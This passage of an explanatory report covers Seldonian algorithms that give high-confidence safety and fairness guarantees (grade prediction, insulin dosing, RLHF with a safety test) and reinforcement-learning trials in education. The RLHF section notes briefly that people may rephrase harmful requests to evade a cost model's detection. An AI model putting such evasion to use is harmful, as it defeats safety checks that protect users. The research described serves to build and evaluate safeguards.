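Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious. For 20 harmed people in 1,000, it gives an upper limit of 5.9%, while the more common Student's t-test gives about 2.7%. The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is usually only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one.

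Quasi-Seldonian algorithms can need much less data. In the job-applicant example, the Seldonian algorithm needed data on about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution in more than half of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed about 10,000, and it still broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

However, the approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and there is little data. If a candidate harms none of 20 people, the measurements don't vary, so the t-test adds no margin and the candidate passes. But a policy that harms 10% of people has a 12% chance of harming none of 20, so it would pass more than twice as often as δ = 0.05 allows.

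In the paper's main experiments, the algorithms that predicted grades and adjusted insulin doses were quasi-Seldonian. For classification, the researchers tested both types.

### Predicting grades

The first experiment used the records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Several algorithms predicted each student's grade point average over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale.

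The researchers then required a gap of at most 0.05 with δ = 0.05. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms always returned a solution, with gaps between 0.01 and 0.03, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A simple penalty also worked fairly well with λ = 1, where the gap was 0.04, but with λ = 0.1 the gap was 0.26. A user could not easily have known in advance which value was right.

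This experiment is better evidence that the method can produce fair predictions than that it fails at most 5% of the time, because the training sets were almost identical. The researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time.

The classification experiment tested the failure rate more directly. The task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness between men and women:

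| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | 0.35 |

For each definition and each size of training set, the researchers ran 250 trials with randomly drawn students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials in every case. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit for at least one definition. The comparison was partly unequal because neither method was designed for all five definitions, but both often failed on small training sets even for definitions they were designed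 to enforce. On small sets, the Seldonian algorithms were sometimes less accurate and often returned nothing, but with enough data they were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

The tolerances are fairly loose, and a user could choose stricter ones. Some definitions of fairness conflict. In the job-applicant example, the two groups' true averages differ, so no solution can give them both similar average predictions and similar average errors. If a user requires both, the algorithm should return No Solution Found. This leaves people to choose between the definitions, which fits Brunskill's view that society should set the constraints.

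Metevier, Brunskill, Thomas and others extended the approach in 2019 to *contextual bandits*, algorithms that choose one action for each person and observe only that action's result. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, they used real data to avoid unfair behavior when predicting loan repayment and future crimes, and when improving an online tutorial.

### Adjusting insulin

People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The calculator in this experiment used the person's current blood sugar, the carbohydrates in the meal and two personal settings.

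Thomas and colleagues imagined that a doctor had chosen a range for each of the calculator's two settings, and that the calculator drew a random value from each range every day. The algorithm looked for a better pair of ranges among 27 narrower candidates, each covering a quarter of the original area. The named harm was any increase in low blood sugar compared with the original ranges, measured so that very low levels counted most. δ was again 0.05.

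The calculator made only one random choice a day, so the method avoided the long products of weights that make importance sampling unreliable. But a day's data could be used to evaluate a candidate only if that day's settings fell within the candidate's range. After 75 days, each candidate had about 19 days of usable data.

The researchers ran 200 trials with one simulated adult. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new range with one month of data and always did with five, and it never increased low blood sugar. A standard algorithm that picked the range with the best estimated score often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, even though the score penalized that. The standard algorithm needed about 75 days of data to be safe in 95% of trials. By then the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was also returning solutions frequently, so its guarantee added little delay.

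The results held for all ten adults in the simulator and for several other definitions of harm. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts this simulator in place of animal trials for testing such treatments, but the researchers describe the experiment as a proof of principle, not a treatment ready for patients.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The framework does not limit a harm that nobody names, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. In the insulin experiment, the new policies often increased the time with high blood sugar. When the researchers named that increase as the harm instead, the algorithm returned No Solution Found in all 32 trials. This was correct, because every candidate either increased that time or had a worse overall score. With a different, poorer starting range, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar.

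Naming more harms helps, but it requires more data. Each constraint has its own δ, so with ten constraints at 0.05, the chance that at least one fails could be up to 50%. To limit that chance to 5%, the user can set each δ to 0.005. In the Hoeffding example with 1,000 cases, the margin then grows from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and no candidate can pass.

The guarantee also assumes that the training data resemble the people the system will later serve. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 2% of one group and 10% of another. If the second group makes up 20% of the training data, the overall rate is 3.6%, and the model meets a 5% limit in testing. If that group later grows to half of all applicants, the rate rises to 6% and exceeds the limit.

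*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case with an algorithm called Shifty. Brunskill was not an author, but several of her co-authors on the *Science* paper were. If the user knows the new proportions, Shifty reweights the test data to match. In the example, people in the first group get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those in the second get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which gives the correct 6%. If the user knows only a range for each proportion, Shifty looks for the mix that gives the highest upper limit on harm and requires the candidate to pass with that mix.

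In tests on US census records and the Brazilian student data, earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness limits after such a shift, but Shifty's models did not. With enough data, Shifty's models were also as accurate as models without the guarantee. However, Giguere and colleagues created the shifts to fit the method's assumptions. Shifty assumes that only the sizes of the groups change, so it offers no protection if, say, a new school curriculum changes how exam scores relate to later grades. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes separate 2020 work by Chandak and others that extends Seldonian methods to environments that change over time.

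Reusing the test data is another risk. A user who gets No Solution Found may adjust the candidate and try again on the same records. After enough attempts, an unsafe candidate is likely to pass by luck. The insulin algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the same data and allowed for this by dividing δ by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the original policy. This correction works when the user fixes the candidates in advance, but it doesn't cover a user who studies the test results and designs the next candidate around them. In that case, the safest remedy is to test on fresh data.

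When there are too few data, the framework returns No Solution Found and the existing policy stays in place. This is reasonable if that policy is acceptable, but it doesn't help a hospital whose current practice is harming patients. Thomas and colleagues also say the framework may not suit applications that require a decision and have no existing policy to fall back on.

### Language models

Developers often train the language models behind chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) later added a Seldonian safety test to this training. Thomas co-wrote the paper without Brunskill.

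Their method trains two scoring models, a *reward model* on comparisons of helpfulness and a *cost model* on separate comparisons of harmfulness. It then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping a cautious upper estimate of its average cost below a limit. The language model next answers prompts set aside for the safety test, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. The algorithm returns the model only if this bound is acceptable.

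Chittepu and colleagues tried this on three small language models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and compared it with Safe RLHF, a similar method without the safety test. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's response more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The remaining cases were ties.

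They also tested the guarantee with δ = 0.1, and none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model. An algorithm that failed 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of this result. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment gives no evidence of how well the test catches unsafe candidates. In another experiment, with a single trial at each cost limit, both methods met the looser limits, but only the new one met the two strictest.

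The main weakness is that "unsafe" here means a high average score from the cost model. If the cost model doesn't detect some kind of harm, the safety test won't either, however many prompts it uses. A low average can also include a few very harmful responses. The usual limit of zero is somewhat arbitrary too, because the cost model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would fit those comparisons equally well, but could change a language model's result from "safe" to "unsafe".

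The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection and leave this problem to future work.

Many schools and hospitals will buy a model instead of training one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. A buyer could still run just the safety test, which works for any candidate chosen without the test data. But if the model failed, the buyer could not make it safer and could only decline to use it.

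## What happened when these methods were tried with students?

Brunskill and her collaborators have tested learned policies on students in a game and in tutoring software, and have studied a chatbot in an online course. Their clearest gain was in how long players played a game, while gains in learning have been much harder to demonstrate.

### Keeping players in a fractions game

*Refraction* is a puzzle game in which players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. More than 500,000 people had played it, but many of those who found it online soon quit. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues tried to keep them playing by changing the order in which the game introduced its concepts.

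The game had seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, each with two to four levels. The policy chose the next concept at six points, so it left one out. It could not repeat a concept or put an advanced one before its tutorial, which left 560 possible fixed orders. An adaptive policy could also respond to how each player had played. The reward was one point for each concept completed after the first, and the last concept counted only if the player finished a test level.

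For about six weeks, the game had chosen concepts at random for visitors to BrainPOP, an educational website, and 11,300 of them had reached the first choice. These records suited importance sampling because the researchers knew the probability of every choice and the game made at most six per player. To reduce the variance without adding bias, they also weighted the reward for each concept only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices could not have affected it.

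The mix of players changes over time, for example during school holidays. Mandel and colleagues therefore split the records into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period they hadn't used to train it. These tests changed their choice of model. Models with 15 or 20 hidden states predicted players' behavior better than one with 10, even on new data, but the 10-state model produced the best policy. The larger models had captured details of play that didn't help in choosing the next concept.

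The researchers then ran four policies at the same time, each with 500 new players. The adaptive policy earned 32% more reward than either a random order or the order the game's designers had chosen and playtested, and both differences were statistically significant. The gain was 0.38 concepts, or about one level, which implies a rise from roughly 1.2 to 1.6 concepts beyond the first. Neither the best fixed order nor the designers' order differed significantly from the random one.

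The winning policy simply split players about equally between two fixed orders, based on how they did in the introduction. Those who did well seem to have gone on to halves, while the others got spatial reasoning, which involves no mathematics.

In the Stanford Engineering interview, Brunskill stresses that her team predicted a 30% gain in persistence before the test and then found one. The paper's evidence that the prediction was accurate is somewhat weaker. All four observed averages fell within their 95% confidence intervals, but most of the intervals were wide. The researchers had also trained five versions of the adaptive policy and chosen the one with the best test result, which tends to inflate that version's estimate.

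Persistence also doesn't guarantee learning. Mandel and colleagues could not give a final exam because players could quit at any time. They argue that children can't learn from a game they have left, and that finishing a concept takes some mastery, but they acknowledge that players can eventually complete most levels by trial and error. A policy that gives struggling players a concept without mathematics might keep them playing longer without teaching them more about fractions.

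### When the student model was wrong

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Brunskill measured learning using tutoring software with 155 activities on fractions for fourth and fifth graders. They first used data from more than 1,000 students to fit a *student model*, which predicts how each activity changes what a student knows. In simulations, this model predicted that adaptive policies would raise test scores. They then compared five policies in an experiment with more than 300 students and found no significant difference on the final test.

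One reason was time. Students with the simplest policy, which gave only standard practice problems, completed about 48 problems on average, while those with the other policies completed 28 or fewer. The simulations had assumed 40 for everyone.

There is a more general problem with simulating a policy in the model that produced it. The simulated students learn exactly as the policy assumes, so the policy looks good even if real students learn differently. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose testing each policy under several student models instead. Each row of the matrix is a policy, each column is a model, and each cell is the predicted result. Here is an invented example with scores out of 16:

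| Policy | Model A: students never forget | Model B: students forget skills they don't review |
|---|---|---|
| Finish one skill, then move on for good | 12 | 7 |
| Rotate through all the skills | 10 | 9 |
| Finish one skill, then review it at intervals | 11 | 10 |

A researcher who trusted model A would choose the first policy and expect it to beat rotation by two points. If model B is more accurate, students will score two points lower than with rotation. The third policy beats rotation under both models, so it is a safer choice for a trial even though it isn't the best under model A.

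The three researchers used this method to choose a policy for a second experiment. The policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had probably mastered. The models predicted that it would beat the standard practice policy by between 0.31 and 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted a margin of at least one point. In the experiment, which had 220 students, the average final score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the standard one. Students with the new policy had improved slightly more since the first test, by 1.55 points against 1.32, but this difference was not significant.

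The models made different assumptions about how students learn, but all of them used the earlier records to set how long each problem would take. Students in those records had often solved a problem quickly because they had already practiced on many others. When the new policy gave the same problems first, students took much longer. The new students also differed from the earlier ones. A matrix can reveal when a policy depends on one model's assumptions, but not when all the models share a mistake.

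### How often has RL helped students?

After these disappointing results, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed earlier attempts to use RL to decide what students should do next. Their 2019 review covered 41 studies in 34 papers, going back to the 1960s. In 21 studies, at least one RL policy significantly outperformed every baseline, usually on a final test or on the time taken to master the material. Ten found no significant difference, four had mixed results, and four found a benefit only for low-performing students. In one study, a baseline won. (These categories add up to 40, so the review seems to have left one study out of its breakdown.)

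The success rate depended heavily on the task. RL beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies of simple associations, such as foreign words and their translations. In a 1972 experiment on German vocabulary, Richard Atkinson found that, compared with students given random words, those who chose their own did 53% better and those taught with a computed policy did 108% better. Psychologists understand this kind of learning fairly well, and a tutor can use a model of forgetting to decide when to bring a word back.

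RL did much worse with material in which one topic builds on another, as in most school mathematics. No study of this kind found that RL beat all its baselines. In such material, what a student can learn next may depend on everything that came before, so a model needs far more data. RL did better at choosing between types of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem. Four of ten such studies found an overall benefit, and another four found a benefit only for low performers.

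The positive results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Of the 24 studies that the review counted as finding a benefit, overall or for low performers, 17 compared RL only with weak alternatives, either a random order or other RL policies with no record of success. Of the other 17 studies, only 6 did so. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found that RL was significantly better overall. The researchers had also not published their own unsuccessful second experiment before describing it in the review, and other unsuccessful trials may never have been published.

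### Slower students and the average learner

Brunskill reports in her research statement that adaptive math software may give some students too little support if it uses a popular type of student model with parameters fitted to the whole population.

*Knowledge tracing*, a common model of this type, estimates the probability that a student has learned a skill and updates it after every answer. The tutor typically stops practice on that skill when the probability reaches 95%. Suppose the fitted model has these values:

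- 20% of students know the skill at the start.
- Each problem teaches the skill to 30% of those who don't yet know it.
- Students who don't know the skill guess correctly 30% of the time.
- Students who know it make a slip 10% of the time.

If p is the current probability, a correct answer changes it to 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)], and a wrong answer changes it to 0.1p / [0.1p + 0.7(1 − p)]. The model then adds 30% of the gap to 100%, because the student may have learned from the problem.

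If a student gets two problems wrong and then three right, the model estimates a 98% probability that the student has learned the skill, so the tutor moves on. But if each problem has only a 5% chance of teaching this student the skill, the same answers imply a probability of just 74%. About a quarter of such students would move on without having learned it. The tutor could require a higher probability for everyone, but faster students would then spend more time on skills they already have. Estimating each student's own learning rate would be better, though a few answers give little evidence about it.

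### An RL tutor for children

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) tested RL on a different kind of decision. Children in grades 3 to 5 worked through a story in which they had to find the volume and weight of a box of chocolates. When a child sent a message, an AI guide chose one of four replies: a direct hint, a guiding question or prompt, encouragement, or a smiley face. Brunskill was the senior author, and the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024.

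The reward was mostly the child's improvement on an eight-question test. The researchers subtracted a tiny amount for each hint, added a little each time the child marked a reply as helpful, and subtracted eight points if the child quit. The policy used eight facts about the child, including grade, first test score and anxiety about math.

In the first trial, the researchers randomly assigned 269 children to the RL version and 70 to a control version. They excluded children who had taken a test twice, which left 258 and 68. The RL group improved by 0.84 points on average and the control group by 0.44, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The policy was still changing after 28 updates. Each update used data from only about ten children, whose starting scores varied a lot.

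For a second trial, the researchers used the first trial's records to produce a fixed policy. They compared 108 training setups by weighted importance sampling and chose one that imitated the average behavior of the changing policy. They then randomly assigned a new group of children, from areas with lower household incomes, to this policy or the control. The 17 children analyzed in the policy group gained 0.70 on average, while the 18 in the control group lost 0.22. Again, the difference was not significant (p = 0.281).

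The paper's title refers to children who scored 0 to 2 on the first test. With the RL version, these children gained an average of 2.02 points in the first trial and 2.29 in the second. But there were only 41 of them in the first trial and seven in the second. Children with very low scores also tend to do better on a second test anyway, so the comparison with similar children in the control group is more informative. The difference between the groups was significant only in the second trial (p = 0.013), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With three score groups in each of two trials, a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.008.

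In *Learning2*, an undated poster, Nie and Brunskill describe the policy as "helpful for initially low performers" in a randomized trial. Assignment was random, but the claim is too strong because it rests on small subgroups. A larger trial would have to confirm it.

It is also unclear how much RL itself contributed. The control version had no story, guide or hints, so the trials measured the effect of the whole package. Ruan and colleagues think the guide was probably responsible, because an earlier study found no benefit from a story with ordinary step-by-step hints. They also note that children at every level spent longer on the RL version, but only the low scorers seemed to benefit. Still, neither trial included a guide that chose its replies at random, which might have helped just as much.

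Brunskill reports that in another of her projects, students remembered substantially more with a chatbot than with flashcards. The difference was half a standard deviation, in a study where students could choose how much to use the tools. Both tools used the same algorithm to order the material, so the gain came from the form of the practice rather than from a better ordering policy.

### Access to GPT-4

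General-purpose chatbots offer personal help without a specially trained teaching policy. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie and colleagues (2024), including Brunskill, studied the effect of offering one in a very large online coding course. They gave a randomly chosen group of students free access to GPT-4 through a chat window built into the course, and told them about it.

Engagement fell significantly when students were offered GPT-4, even though new features usually make students more engaged and had done so in earlier experiments in the same course. The comparison includes everyone offered GPT-4, whether or not they used it, so differences between keen and reluctant users cannot explain the result. In a survey after the course, only about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the class, which suggests that few students in the comparison group were getting the same help elsewhere.

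The effect varied by country. Students from countries with a low Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, became more engaged when they had access. This is a subgroup result, but it matters for Brunskill's hope that software can reach people without good schools.

Nie and colleagues also found higher exam scores among students who adopted GPT-4. This is weaker evidence than the fall in engagement, because students chose whether to use GPT-4, and those who did may have differed in motivation or ability. The exam was also optional, so if the offer of GPT-4 changed who took the exam, even comparing the average scores of the two original groups could mislead.

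A chatbot that waits for questions also leaves students to work out what help they need. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School who is not part of Brunskill's group, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know". Her team built an AI tutor for Python that also adjusts the difficulty of practice problems to each student. A draft paper from March 2026 gives early evidence that this adjustment helps. This suggests that choosing the next problem well can still matter when students have a capable chatbot.
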